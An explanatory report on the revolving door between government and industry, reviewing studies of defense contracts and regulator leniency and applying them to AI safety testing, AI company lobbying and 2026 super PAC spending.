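Contract studies can directly examine what happens after companies hire former officials. In *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, Emery and Faccio (2025) examined the careers of 420,153 people in top jobs at 12,869 companies from 2000 through 2018 and identified those who had worked at any of 187 federal agencies. In an average year, 52 percent of the companies had at least one former official in a top job, and 18 percent had one who had joined within two years of leaving an agency. More of these recent hires came from the Defense Department than from any other agency, but the study covers the whole executive branch and omits engineers and contract managers below the top ranks.

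Emery and Faccio compared each company's dealings with one agency over time. If a software company hires a former Navy official, its Navy contracts might increase because the company is growing or because the Navy is buying more software from everyone. They controlled for both possibilities, and for any permanent tie between the company and the Navy, such as neighboring offices. Their estimate therefore reflects changes in the company's business with the Navy that neither its other sales nor the Navy's other purchases explain.

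The next table shows the change, in percentage points, in the hiring company's yearly chance of winning any contract from the official's former agency, compared with three or more years before the hire. It covers officials who moved within two years. The second column of results compares the hiring companies with similar companies in the same industry that made no such hire.

| Time relative to the hire | All companies | Matched companies |
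|---|---|---|
| Two years before | +1.1 | +1.1 |
| One year before | +2.1* | +1.4 |
| Year of the hire | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| One year after | +2.2* | +2.5* |
| Two years after | +2.4* | +3.1* |
| Three or more years after | +2.0* | +2.1 |

*Statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

A given company's chance of having a contract with a given agency averaged only 2.75 percent a year, because most companies never deal with most agencies. Relative to that average, the chance rose by 74 to 87 percent after a hire. But companies that hire former officials probably already sell more to government, and the average chance in the matched sample was 5.6 percent. Relative to that higher average, the matched results show increases of 38 to 56 percent, which may be a fairer summary. Either way, the yearly chance of a contract rose by two or three percentage points.

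No such rise occurred when officials joined more than two years after leaving the agency. Half of these officials had been gone for 14 years or more, and their contacts and inside knowledge were presumably out of date.

### Why Emery and Faccio favor the knowledge hypothesis

Emery and Faccio argue that timing can distinguish the two explanations. An official who trades favors for a job has to grant them before leaving government, so the company's contracts should rise before the hire. If the company wants the official for expertise or contacts, the official can help only after being hired.

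By that test, the results slightly favor knowledge. In the full sample, the increase in the year before the hire was nearly as large as the increases that followed. But that earlier increase was smaller and not statistically significant in the matched sample, and it may partly reflect companies hiring officials to help carry out contracts they had just won. Emery and Faccio also think companies tend to make these hires when they expect more business with an agency. If so, growing sales may lead to the hire rather than result from it, which is one reason they call their main findings descriptive.

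Emery and Faccio then looked at presidential appointees who moved to industry in the year after a presidential election. Favors seemed most likely in this group because the appointees had power and many could see that their jobs were ending. The study found no significant rise in contracts before the move. Its best estimate for the year before was an increase of almost 5 percentage points, about twice the effect after an ordinary hire, but the margin of error included zero. This result doesn't support the quid pro quo hypothesis, but the test was so imprecise that it could easily have missed a real effect.

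Evidence from departures also counts against the knowledge hypothesis. If a company was winning contracts because of an official's expertise, its awards should fall when that official leaves. The estimates turned negative three or more years after a departure, but the decline was small enough to be due to chance. Colleagues may have learned what the official knew by then, or the official may have mattered less than the award figures suggest.

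### Higher prices after the award

Whatever the motive for hiring former officials, the government seems to have paid more as a result. Emery and Faccio checked about 10.6 million contracts for price increases after signing and found them in about 1.2 percent. The chance of an increase was 1.24 percentage points higher, more than double, if the company employed someone who had recently left the agency when the contract was signed. When prices rose, the increase was 24 percent larger for these companies. Officials who had left the agency long before again made no significant difference.

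Emery and Faccio found the effect only in fixed-price contracts, which agencies tend to use for straightforward purchases, and not in cost-plus contracts, under which the agency reimburses the company's costs and adds a fee. If the explanation were that companies hire former officials to handle complicated projects, which run over budget anyway, the effect should be strongest in cost-plus work. Emery and Faccio suggest that a company may bid low to win the work and then count on its former official to help raise the price.

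They put the total cost at $27.5 billion over 19 years, in three steps:

1. Companies without a recent leaver raised the price on 0.86 percent of contracts, by an average of 188 percent, which adds 1.62 percent to the average contract.
2. Companies with one raised the price on 2.10 percent of contracts, by an average of 238 percent, which adds 5.00 percent.
3. The difference is 3.38 percent, and the companies with recent leavers signed contracts worth $813 billion.

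This figure is probably too high. The calculation applies the average percentage increase to every dollar, but in the same study, percentage increases were much smaller on large contracts, where most of the money is. Increases that triple a contract's price also suggest that some revisions bought extra work, which would not be a loss to the public. The finding that prices rose more often is more reliable than the dollar total.

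It also shows how hiring former officials can hurt the government even if the knowledge hypothesis is correct. A former official may know which office approves price changes, what justification it accepts and whom to call, and a company can lawfully use that expertise to make the government pay more.

### The Druyun case

Darleen Druyun's dealings with Boeing over the tanker lease are a proven quid pro quo. While still at the Air Force, Druyun agreed to an inflated price for the planes and gave Boeing confidential information about a competitor in return for a well-paid job at Boeing. She pleaded guilty to a corruption felony and received a nine-month sentence. Boeing fired two executives over the affair, and a former Boeing executive also went to prison, according to press reports that Luechinger and Moser cite.

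The contract study could hardly have detected this. Its main measure is whether a company won any contract from an agency in a given year, and Boeing sells to the Air Force every year, so the result would have been the same with or without Druyun. The canceled lease might not appear in the award data at all. One corrupt hire would also barely change an average over more than four million combinations of company, agency and year.

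The case and the averages are compatible, because most hires may involve no exchange of favors even if a few do enormous damage. Emery and Faccio acknowledge that they could rule out such exchanges only if they could identify every situation in which one might occur. The award data also cover only who wins contracts, so they don't show whether officials go easy on companies they hope to join.

### What lobbyists' contacts are worth

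The knowledge hypothesis covers both expertise and contacts. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) comes close to separating the two by following lobbyists who had once worked for a U.S. senator. When that senator left office, the revenue these lobbyists brought in fell by 24 percent. They still understood Senate procedure just as well, but they had lost their contact in the Senate.

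Emery and Faccio list this result among the evidence for quid pro quos, but it shows only that clients pay for access, not that senators gave them anything in return. It also covers lobbyists for all kinds of clients. Still, most defense lobbyists have worked in government, and the result suggests that contractors are paying many of them partly for their connections.

Evidence that lobbying or donations change contract awards is harder to find. Many members of Congress whom contractors fund would favor defense spending anyway, so a convincing study needs a change in connections that the companies did not choose. In *Political Connections and the Allocation of Procurement Contracts*, Goldman, Rocholl and So (2013) used two elections that changed who held power, the 1994 midterms and the 2000 presidential election. They classified S&P 500 companies by their directors' past political posts,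 then compared each company's contracts before and after the change.

According to Luechinger and Moser's summary, companies with former politicians on their boards had faster growth in contracts after power changed hands, and these ties seemed to matter more than the companies' campaign donations. They also cite a study of a corruption scandal around a prominent lobbyist. When the scandal brought more scrutiny of lobbying, the shares of companies that spent more on it fell further, so investors evidently thought the spending had been profitable.

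Neither study isolates the defense industry, and neither measures appropriations, the sums Congress sets aside for weapons. A contractor could gain far more from a larger budget for fighter jets than from a slightly bigger share of the existing one. The evidence on defense is therefore better for hiring than for lobbying and donations.

### From contracts to safety rules

In government purchasing, these methods can show that a connection is worth money to a company, roughly when the benefit arrives, and whether the government pays more afterward. Applying them to AI safety standards raises several problems.

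Event studies require publicly traded shares, which some of the most important AI developers lacked until recently. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have been listed for years. SpaceX, which has an AI division, went public in June 2026 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Anthropic followed on November 19, valued at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026). By June, OpenAI had filed confidentially for a share offering but had not decided on the timing (Wehner, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, 2026).

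Even for the listed companies, there are too few appointments to detect an effect on share prices. The margins of error in the Pentagon study imply that the typical company's shares moved by about 2.5 percent on an ordinary day for reasons unrelated to the market. With that much noise, researchers need around 36 appointments to detect an average effect of 0.82 percent. For Anthropic, a 2.5 percent move is about $37 billion, far more than any plausible value of one former employee in government. Its shares had also traded for only about two weeks by early December, too short a time to estimate how they normally move.

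Luechinger and Moser subtracted industry-wide stock movements from each company's returns because they wanted to find favors to one company at its rivals' expense. But if AI developers persuaded a government to drop a testing requirement, all of them might gain, and subtracting the industry's average movement would remove that shared gain, however large the sample. Leaving the industry's movement in would not show whether dropping the test had reduced safety, because shares would also rise if the test had been expensive and useless.

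The contract study has a similar limitation. Its method works because thousands of companies deal separately with dozens of agencies. A safety standard usually covers every large developer at once, so there is no unconnected company to compare with the connected ones.

Emery and Faccio also counted the binding requirements in federal rules that apply to each industry and found that companies hired more former officials from an agency after its rules became stricter. Among companies that an agency regulated, a large increase in requirements (one standard deviation) was followed by 16 to 29 percent more of these hires the next year. The lower figure, which accounts for general changes at each agency, is only marginally significant. Software publishers were among the least regulated industries in the data, with an average of 276 requirements, compared with about 70,000 for makers of pesticides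 and other farm chemicals. If governments add rules for AI, developers will probably hire more people from the agencies that write them, and compliance work could explain the entire increase.

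## How regulators act before joining the firms they oversee

Defense contracts can show what a company gained by hiring a former official, but they show little about how officials use regulatory power before they leave office. A safety regulator might favor a company by skipping an inspection or leaving a flaw out of a report, and neither would appear in data on prices and awards. The best evidence on such decisions comes from patents, insurance, securities, banking and credit ratings. In several of these fields, researchers can match a decision to the person who made it and check later whether it was sound.

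### How a job prospect can push officials either way

Che (1995), in *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion*, challenged the usual view that officials who hope for industry jobs regulate less well. DeHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) summarize the model in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* An official can spend time at the agency building technical expertise or building connections with colleagues that would help a future employer lobby the agency. If employers pay for expertise, the official builds it and becomes a better regulator, but if they pay for connections, the official spends more time networking and less on enforcement.

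In another version of the model, officials learn nothing at the agency that employers can use. Employers want talented people and judge talent by an official's enforcement record, so officials work harder to build a good one. The most talented officials tend to leave, but the agency still benefits from allowing them to, because everyone who hopes to follow them works harder too.

Che even found a possible benefit in collusion. An official who hopes for a corrupt deal with a company may monitor it more closely to make a deal more likely, and some of those deals will fall through, leaving closer monitoring without the corruption.

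A small example with invented numbers shows how the direction can flip. An inspector decides how many tests to run on a company's product. With no industry job in prospect, she would run ten. Running more means extra work and running fewer means trouble with her boss, and either costs her $500 times the square of the difference from ten. An industry job would be worth $400,000 to her, so each percentage point of added chance is worth $4,000. Her best choice is therefore:

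tests = 10 + (value of one more test to her job prospects ÷ $1,000)

| What employers reward | Effect of one more test on her chance of a job | Tests she runs |
|---|---|---|
| No industry job in prospect | None | 10 |
| Skill | +1 point | 14 |
| Favors | −1 point | 6 |
| Skill at other companies (+1), favors at the tested company (−1.5) | −0.5 point | 8 |
| The same, but the tested company matters less to her (−0.5) | +0.5 point | 12 |

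Employers want the same things in the last two rows. Only the inspector's dependence on the company she is testing changes, and that is enough to make her strict instead of lenient.

Officials also have to guess what employers want, and past hires help them do so. In an early version of *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, De Chiara and Schwarz argue that hiring former regulators publicly signals that a company is committed to rewarding lenient ones. A company could therefore encourage leniency without discussing a job with the official currently judging it.

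### Leniency toward future employers

The clearest evidence of leniency comes from the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office, whose examiners decide whether to grant patents. Many examiners later join the law firms that file applications for inventors. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked about a million applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired those examiners. The office assigns applications more or less at random within each technical specialty, so examiners could not pick easy applications from firms they liked.

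Patent examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to the firms that later hired them. The lowest estimate, 8.5 percentage points, compares each examiner's decisions on applications from their future employer with their decisions on applications from other firms, and allows for differences in the quality of firms' applications. Examiners were also about 5 percentage points more likely to approve applications from other firms in the same ZIP code as their future employer. Those firms had not hired them but plausibly might have.

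An honest examiner might admire a firm's applications and later join the firm for the same reason. Several findings make that unlikely to be the whole story:

- The effect averaged 7.4 points in years of weak private job growth and 16 points in years of strong growth. Admiration for a firm's work shouldn't depend on the job market.
- Examiners who later left for law firms approved more applications from firms near their old universities, where they tended to find jobs. Examiners who stayed at the office did not.
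- Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations from later patents. Citations are a rough measure of quality, but they suggest that weaker applications were getting through.

Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that none of this requires an explicit deal. An examiner who wants a job may prefer not to irritate the people who could offer one.

Across all their decisions, the examiners who left granted patents that received 6 to 9 percent more citations than those their colleagues granted. An agency that checked only the average quality of their work would have rated them above their peers and missed the favoritism.

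State insurance commissioners have much more power than patent examiners. They decide when to examine an insurer's finances and what the insurer must do about the findings. In *The Revolving Door and Insurance Solvency Regulation*, Tenekedjieva (2021) traced the careers of 271 commissioners who served between 2000 and 2018. About 37 percent later worked in the insurance industry. While in office, these commissioners conducted 9 percent fewer exams a year than the others, after adjusting for differences between states and for each department's budget, staff and number of insurers.

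Commissioners who later joined the industry did fewer exams, and the evidence suggests those exams were also less well targeted. These commissioners were about 14 percent less likely to examine an insurer ahead of schedule, and they reacted less when an insurer's capital fell. Their exams were also 7 percent less likely to make an insurer correct its published accounts.

Tenekedjieva estimates that this leniency may cost consumers up to $27 billion a year. That figure is much less certain than the findings on exams. It is based on how much an insurer's sales drop after it corrects its accounts, but customers who leave one insurer may pay just as much to another. An earlier paper, *Regulator Performance, Regulatory Environment and Outcomes* (Grace and Phillips, 2008), found that in states that regulated car insurance prices, those prices were only mildly higher under commissioners who later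 joined the industry.

Tenekedjieva's insurance study also examined what happened when 12 states changed their revolving-door laws. All but one of the 14 changes made the law stricter. Most of the laws barred former officials from lobbying their old department, representing others before it or helping companies they had regulated. The laws covered state officials in general, so lawmakers were probably not reacting to insurance commissioners' conduct.

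After the laws became stricter, commissioners who later joined the industry increased their exam rate relative to other commissioners. Before the change, their exams of large insurers, the most likely future employers, were 4.1 percent less likely than other commissioners' exams to force a correction. Afterward, they were 1.5 percent more likely.

If leniency depended only on what kind of person joins the industry, the laws should not have changed how the same people behaved. But stricter laws may also have changed who joined, which could account for part of the improvement. A commissioner who had planned to trade on contacts might have taken another job, leaving a more expert group to move into insurance.

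### Strictness as a way to get hired

At the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, the prospect of a private job seems to be associated with tougher enforcement. DeHaan and colleagues studied 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the study, 31 percent had left for private law firms. They measured how tough enforcement was by the damages the SEC collected, whether prosecutors also brought criminal charges, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive.

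Lawyers who joined firms that specialized in defending clients against the SEC had been stricter on all three measures. Moving from a typical level of specialization to the 75th percentile was associated with:

- 28 percent higher damages
- a 6.8 percent higher likelihood of criminal proceedings
- a 7.4 percent higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive.

These future employers were law firms, not the companies the lawyers had prosecuted. A law firm that defends clients against the SEC benefits from hiring a lawyer who knows how the agency builds a case, and it has little reason to resent tough enforcement, which brings in clients. The pattern was weaker on some measures for lawyers who worked in Washington, close to the SEC's leadership, and for those who joined firms with many SEC alumni, possibly because connections mattered more in those jobs.

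The study's major limitation is that it includes only cases in which the SEC filed civil charges. The most valuable favor a lawyer could do for a company might be to drop the matter before that point, and the SEC doesn't disclose whom it investigated but didn't charge. deHaan and colleagues looked for indirect signs of this in heavily publicized cases, where lawyers had less freedom to drop charges, and found none. Hayes (2015), in *Discussion of "The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes"*, still judged the study too limited to support meaningful conclusions. That seems too harsh for the narrower claim that lawyers heading for specialist firms were not lenient with defendants once a case was in court.

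For *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) collected about 34,000 online résumés of current and former banking regulators. More regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was harsh, the opposite of what we would expect if banks rewarded leniency with jobs. At those times, even more people entered regulation than left it.

Lucca and colleagues think these flows fit a "regulatory schooling" explanation, in which people learn complicated rules at an agency and then sell that knowledge to industry. This would give regulators a reason to favor complicated rules, which is also a problem. Lucca and colleagues admit that the test is somewhat naive. It counts how many people moved but doesn't show how each had treated the banks. A bank under pressure might hire more compliance staff of every kind, including regulators who had been lenient.

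Research on what happens after a hire also suggests that banks want expertise. Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, found that financial firms became less risky after hiring a former regulator. In the next quarter, firm-specific share-price volatility fell by about 7.5 percent of its average. Most results were stronger for hires from agencies that supervise banks' soundness, such as the Federal Reserve, than for hires from market regulators, such as the SEC. Employers therefore seem to want different things from former officials even within financial regulation. Shive and Forster found little sign of lower fines around the time of a hire, although they could count only public penalties.

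There is less evidence on rule-writing, and it conflicts. Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang report that regulators who go through the revolving door regulate more, enforce more strictly and manage more complex rules than their peers. But federal regulators who keep their pay low enough to avoid post-employment restrictions tend to issue fewer rules, and those rules tend to cost companies less.

### Rating analysts and the problem of paid judges

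Credit-rating agencies are the closest parallel to the outside auditors that AI developers agreed to hire under the White House accord. The agencies judge how likely a security is to default, and the issuer pays for the rating. Their analysts often move to the investment banks that sell those securities.

In *The Job Rating Game*, Kempf (2019) linked the careers of 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's to 24,406 ratings issued from 2000 through 2009. The ratings covered securitized products, which bundle loans and other debts into securities. Kempf measured accuracy using corrections later made by a separate team at Moody's, so analysts could not influence the measure. An analyst who was one standard deviation more accurate than colleagues rating similar products was 78 percent more likely to get a job at a prestigious investment bank, an increase of 5.5 percentage points.

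The prospect of such a job also appears to have improved analysts' work. Kempf estimated the effect using sudden changes in banks' demand for staff and the departures of colleagues who had started at Moody's in the same year. When an analyst's chance of a bank job rose by one standard deviation, the analyst's accuracy improved by 38 to 44 percent.

But analysts who gave generous ratings to one bank's deals were more likely to get a job at that bank. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found the same favoritism by comparing analysts' ratings with those of other agencies. Before changing jobs, analysts inflated their future employers' ratings, but there was no evidence that they inflated other companies' ratings. The effect was modest, which Tabakovic and Wollmann read as roughly a tenth of a standard deviation in ratings.

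In the 2017 version of the paper, Kempf concluded that analysts probably had more incentive to be accurate than to flatter banks. They were almost four times as likely to move to a bank whose products they were not rating, so a good general reputation helped them more than the favor of one bank.

That conclusion has a serious limitation because Kempf compared analysts with colleagues at the same agency. The agencies had broadly inflated ratings of securitized products before the 2008 financial crisis, so an analyst could be more accurate than those colleagues and still be far too optimistic. The study cannot detect a bias that the whole agency shares, such as one from depending on issuers for fees. AI auditors could face the same pressure even if none of their staff wanted to work for a developer, because a developer that dislikes an audit can hire a different firm next time.

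### Why the findings conflict

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from what they compare. Kempf noticed that studies of how officials treated the company that later hired them tend to find favoritism, while studies of officials' overall strictness tend not to. Both findings can be right, because an official can be strict with most companies and still favor a future employer.

| Officials | Did they judge their future employers? | Main finding |
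|---|---|---|
| Patent examiners | Yes | Lenient toward future and likely employers |
| Insurance commissioners | Often | Lenient overall, more so toward large insurers |
| SEC lawyers | Rarely, since they joined defense firms | Stricter before joining specialist firms |
| Bank regulators | Unknown | More departures when enforcement was strict |
| Rating analysts | Sometimes | More accurate overall, generous to the future employer |

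Insurance commissioners don't fit Kempf's pattern, because they were lenient across their whole record. Tenekedjieva suspects that state regulators are generally softer on industry than federal ones. The work the commissioners did afterward may also explain their leniency. Among those whose industry jobs were clear enough to classify, 54 percent did government-relations work, which relies on contacts. In Che's model, demand for contacts makes officials lenient.

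The visibility of an official's work also matters. An SEC lawyer's name appears in court records and Moody's publishes its ratings, so any potential employer can see a strong record. A patent examiner's strictness is most obvious to the law firm handling the application, which sees the examiner's name on every notice. Supervisors often approve junior examiners' decisions with little scrutiny, so a strict examiner annoys that firm and impresses few others.

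Regulators who do technical work should tend to be stricter, because the work teaches them skills that employers will pay for. The SEC and bank studies are consistent with that, but patent examination is also highly technical, and law firms advertise the former examiners on their staff. Technical difficulty makes expertise valuable, but it doesn't remove the temptation to please a particular employer. It may also make lenient decisions harder for outsiders to recognize.

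The number of possible employers probably matters most. Moody's analysts could offend one bank and still find work at another. An official with fewer alternatives is more like the inspector in the example above who runs eight tests.

### A government office that tests a handful of developers' models

An official at an office like CAISI, the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models, judges a large share of the companies that might later offer them a job, because only a few companies train frontier models. In that respect the official resembles a patent examiner more than a Moody's analyst. Universities, nonprofits and audit firms also hire people who can test models, but a developer can usually pay much more.

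Developers have reason to hire strict testers from the regulator. They need people who can find dangerous flaws before a model's release, and a tester who found one in a competitor's model would have shown that skill. This incentive is weaker when the regulator writes a standard for the whole industry, because every developer may prefer a lenient rule, unless the larger ones want a costly rule to keep out newcomers.

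Publishing test results could change how testers treat the developers they may later join. A tester can build a reputation that any employer can check if the office publishes detailed results and names the people responsible. When results stay confidential, the developer may be the only outsider who knows which tester pressed hardest. Evidence from patents and credit ratings suggests that the most likely problem in such an office is testers who do good work in general but go easier on one or two companies.

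Voluntary testing adds a pressure that most of these officials did not face. An insurer must submit to an exam when its commissioner orders one, whereas CAISI tests models by agreement. Its staff may go easy on a developer to keep access to its next model, even if they never intend to leave government.

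## The AI record: lobbying, election spending and hires from government

Nobody appears to have matched AI safety officials' decisions to their later jobs, as researchers have done with patent examiners and insurance commissioners. The evidence on AI developers consists mostly of lobbying filings, election records and announcements of individual hires, and much of it is less than three years old.

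### Federal lobbying

In 2022, OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia had no federal lobbyists, according to *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) by the political reform group Issue One. The group found that in the second quarter of 2026, those three companies, together with Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, had 324 lobbyists, about two for every three members of Congress.

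The table gives spending for the first half of 2026. The figures come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), Munis' *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* (2026), and The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

| Company | First quarter of 2026 (millions) | Second quarter of 2026 (millions) |
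|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 | $5.99 |
| Google | $2.9 | $3.57 |
| Microsoft | about $2.4* | $2.69 |
| Anthropic | $1.56 | $1.97 |
| Nvidia | about level with 2025 | $1.25 |
| OpenAI | $1.02 | $1.2 |

*Calculated from the 13 percent rise that The Next Web reported for the second quarter.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's lobbying spending is growing fastest, but from a low base. Anthropic's quarterly spending more than quadrupled in a year, from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025, while OpenAI's rose about 80 percent from $560,000. Meta still spent nearly twice as much as the two combined in the second quarter of 2026.

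Meta's quarterly lobbying spending has fluctuated without much of a trend. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta spent $5.8 million, Google $3.6 million and Microsoft $2 million, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026) reported that Meta's spending rose to $6.5 million in the fourth quarter. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reported that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, the latest on file, again the most of any large technology company.

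For the same quarter, POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* puts combined spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, up 23 percent from the second quarter and 61 percent from a year earlier. This total is inconsistent with the table. The 23 percent increase implies that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but their own reports add up to $4.42 million. POGO may have added outside lobbying firms' filings to the companies' own, which would count some money twice because a company with its own lobbyists must include outside firms' fees in its total. POGO's growth rates are therefore more useful here than its dollar figure.

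In the second quarter of 2026, the six companies in the table spent about $16.7 million on federal lobbying, compared with $19.7 million for the eight largest defense contractors.

The totals also depend on which corporate entities are counted. Google's $3.57 million becomes $5.3 million if the total includes everything its parent, Alphabet, reports through its subsidiaries. Issue One puts Microsoft at about $3 million instead of $2.69 million. Comparisons over time need the same definition each quarter, or a change of source will look like a change in lobbying.

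### What a filing reveals and omits

A company with its own lobbyists files a quarterly report with Congress. The report names the lobbyists and lists the total spent, the subjects and bills they raised, and the chambers of Congress and agencies they contacted. Anthropic's report for the second quarter of 2026, for example, listed export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards among its subjects. Its lobbyists contacted both chambers, the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury.

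Meta lobbied on child safety, privacy and energy as well as AI, and the report does not divide its $5.99 million among these subjects, so nobody outside the company can tell how much concerned AI safety. The same problem affects broader estimates. Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026), but a firm that lists AI alongside taxes and trade in a filing reports a single fee for all three.

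A company also doesn't have to report what it asked for. If an Anthropic filing lists "AI safety standards," the company could have wanted a stricter standard, a looser one, or only information about the Commerce Department's plans. The filing doesn't identify which officials its lobbyists met, either.

Some of the increase may have little to do with safety rules, because a company in a dispute with the government will spend more on lobbying whether or not it is trying to influence a standard. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, which forced the company to take models offline and negotiate, and the government delayed OpenAI's release of its latest model. Earlier in the year Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over acceptable uses of Anthropic's technology, and the company reported lobbying on that too.

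Federal filings also omit state lobbying, which matters because the binding American laws on frontier developers are state laws. Munis describes how OpenAI and Anthropic backed competing bills in Illinois. OpenAI's bill would have protected frontier developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused more than $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic's would have required developers to publish safety and child protection plans, and would have set up a system for reporting incidents. If each company had spent $100,000 on its bill, a table of lobbying totals would have shown the same amount for both, without showing that they backed competing bills.

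### Two networks of super PACs

The division between the companies is clearer in election spending. Super PACs funded by the AI industry and its investors spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 election cycle, according to a tally by writer Molly White's Tech Influence Watch, cited in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). For comparison, the defense industry gave $34.8 million in the 2022 midterm cycle, but that figure also includes ordinary donations to candidates. Two networks accounted for most of the AI money.

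Leading the Future favors light regulation and a single national standard that would override state AI laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million. The group spends through Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans.

Public First supports stronger safeguards and also has an arm for each party, one called Jobs and Democracy and the other Defending Our Values. Anthropic is its best-known backer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to a super PAC that advocates AI regulation, according to *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The company gave $40 million to Public First Action in two donations, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight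 over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026).

It is unclear how much of that $40 million went into elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the recipient as a nonprofit associated with Public First and reports that Anthropic barred it from spending the money on elections. Earle calls the same group a super PAC and says it gave $3 million to a committee backing a congressional candidate. The accounts could both be accurate if the restriction covered only one of the donations or if the $3 million came from another donor. Such a restriction has limited effect anyway, because a group that can pay for its policy work with Anthropic's money can spend more of its other money on elections.

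Totals for money raised are much higher than totals for money spent on races. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in contributions from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and to "dark money" groups, which can spend on elections without naming their donors. The $79 million covers only spending on federal races, so it leaves out unspent money, overheads and any spending on state candidates.

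Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million and finished the cycle with just over $20 million. It cannot have spent the entire difference of roughly $80 million on federal candidates, because at least $15 million of the industry's $79 million came from Public First. Some of the launch money may have been pledges that donors had not yet paid, and some probably went to other activities.

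### What happened in the races

The biggest fight took place in June 2026, in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier developers. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Other tallies of the two networks' total spending on Bores range from $21.3 million (Sledge) to $27 million (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

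Bores, Leading the Future's target, lost to Micah Lasher, another state legislator. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and used the victory speech to reject both companies and promise to regulate them. The money may have changed who won the seat without making its holder any friendlier to AI developers. Leading the Future might still consider it well spent if other state legislators now hesitate to sponsor a bill like the RAISE Act.

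The networks spent much less after that. By Sledge's count, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections as of late October. Campaign finance and industry observers told Sledge that the super PACs were reacting to public anger over data centers and lost jobs. The table gives the outcomes of the New York primary and some of the closest races.

| Race | AI-funded spending | Outcome |
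|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | Public First: about $15 million for Alex Bores. Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | American Mission and a pro-data center group: $4.8 million for Darline Graham, Republican | Graham lost |
| Florida 25th, House | Public First: $857,426 for Scott Singer, Republican. Leading the Future: $259,574 for Jared Moskowitz, Democrat | Moskowitz won |
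| Montana 1st, House | Leading the Future: $590,428 for Aaron Flint, Republican | Flint conceded |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $274,485 for Pete Ricketts, Republican | Ricketts won |

In the Florida race, the network that wants light regulation supported the Democrat, and the network that wants stronger safeguards supported the Republican. A candidate's party is therefore a poor guide to which side of the AI industry is backing them.

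Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost. Republicans struggled in many places that night, and voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, so the losses don't show whether the advertising worked. The money may have hurt Graham in South Carolina, where her opponent, Annie Andrews, used it against her in the campaign and nicknamed her "Data Center Darline." Before the election, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

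Overall win rates are a poor measure of influence. Leading the Future put most of its roughly $10 million in general election spending into safe seats, where its candidates would have won anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) criticizes the cryptocurrency industry for the same practice. The main crypto network advertised a success rate of about 92 percent. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were already favored, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

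The combined results for crypto and AI are worse. In *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), White reported that the side backed by the two industries' super PACs had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. Crypto accounted for about $170 million of the $250 million, so this is mainly evidence about crypto.

A super PAC can influence legislation even when the candidates it backs lose. White argues that much of the crypto super PACs' leverage comes from lawmakers' fear of them, and Leading the Future still has more than $20 million to spend on the next cycle. If a member of Congress dropped an AI bill to avoid becoming a target, election results would not show it.

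### Why the direction of influence is unclear

These records show money on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. In the New York primary, the most expensive House primary of the cycle, the network that wants more safeguards outspent its rival by almost two to one. POGO notes that some of the companies favor more oversight. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, therefore oversimplifies in a common way when he tells POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation."

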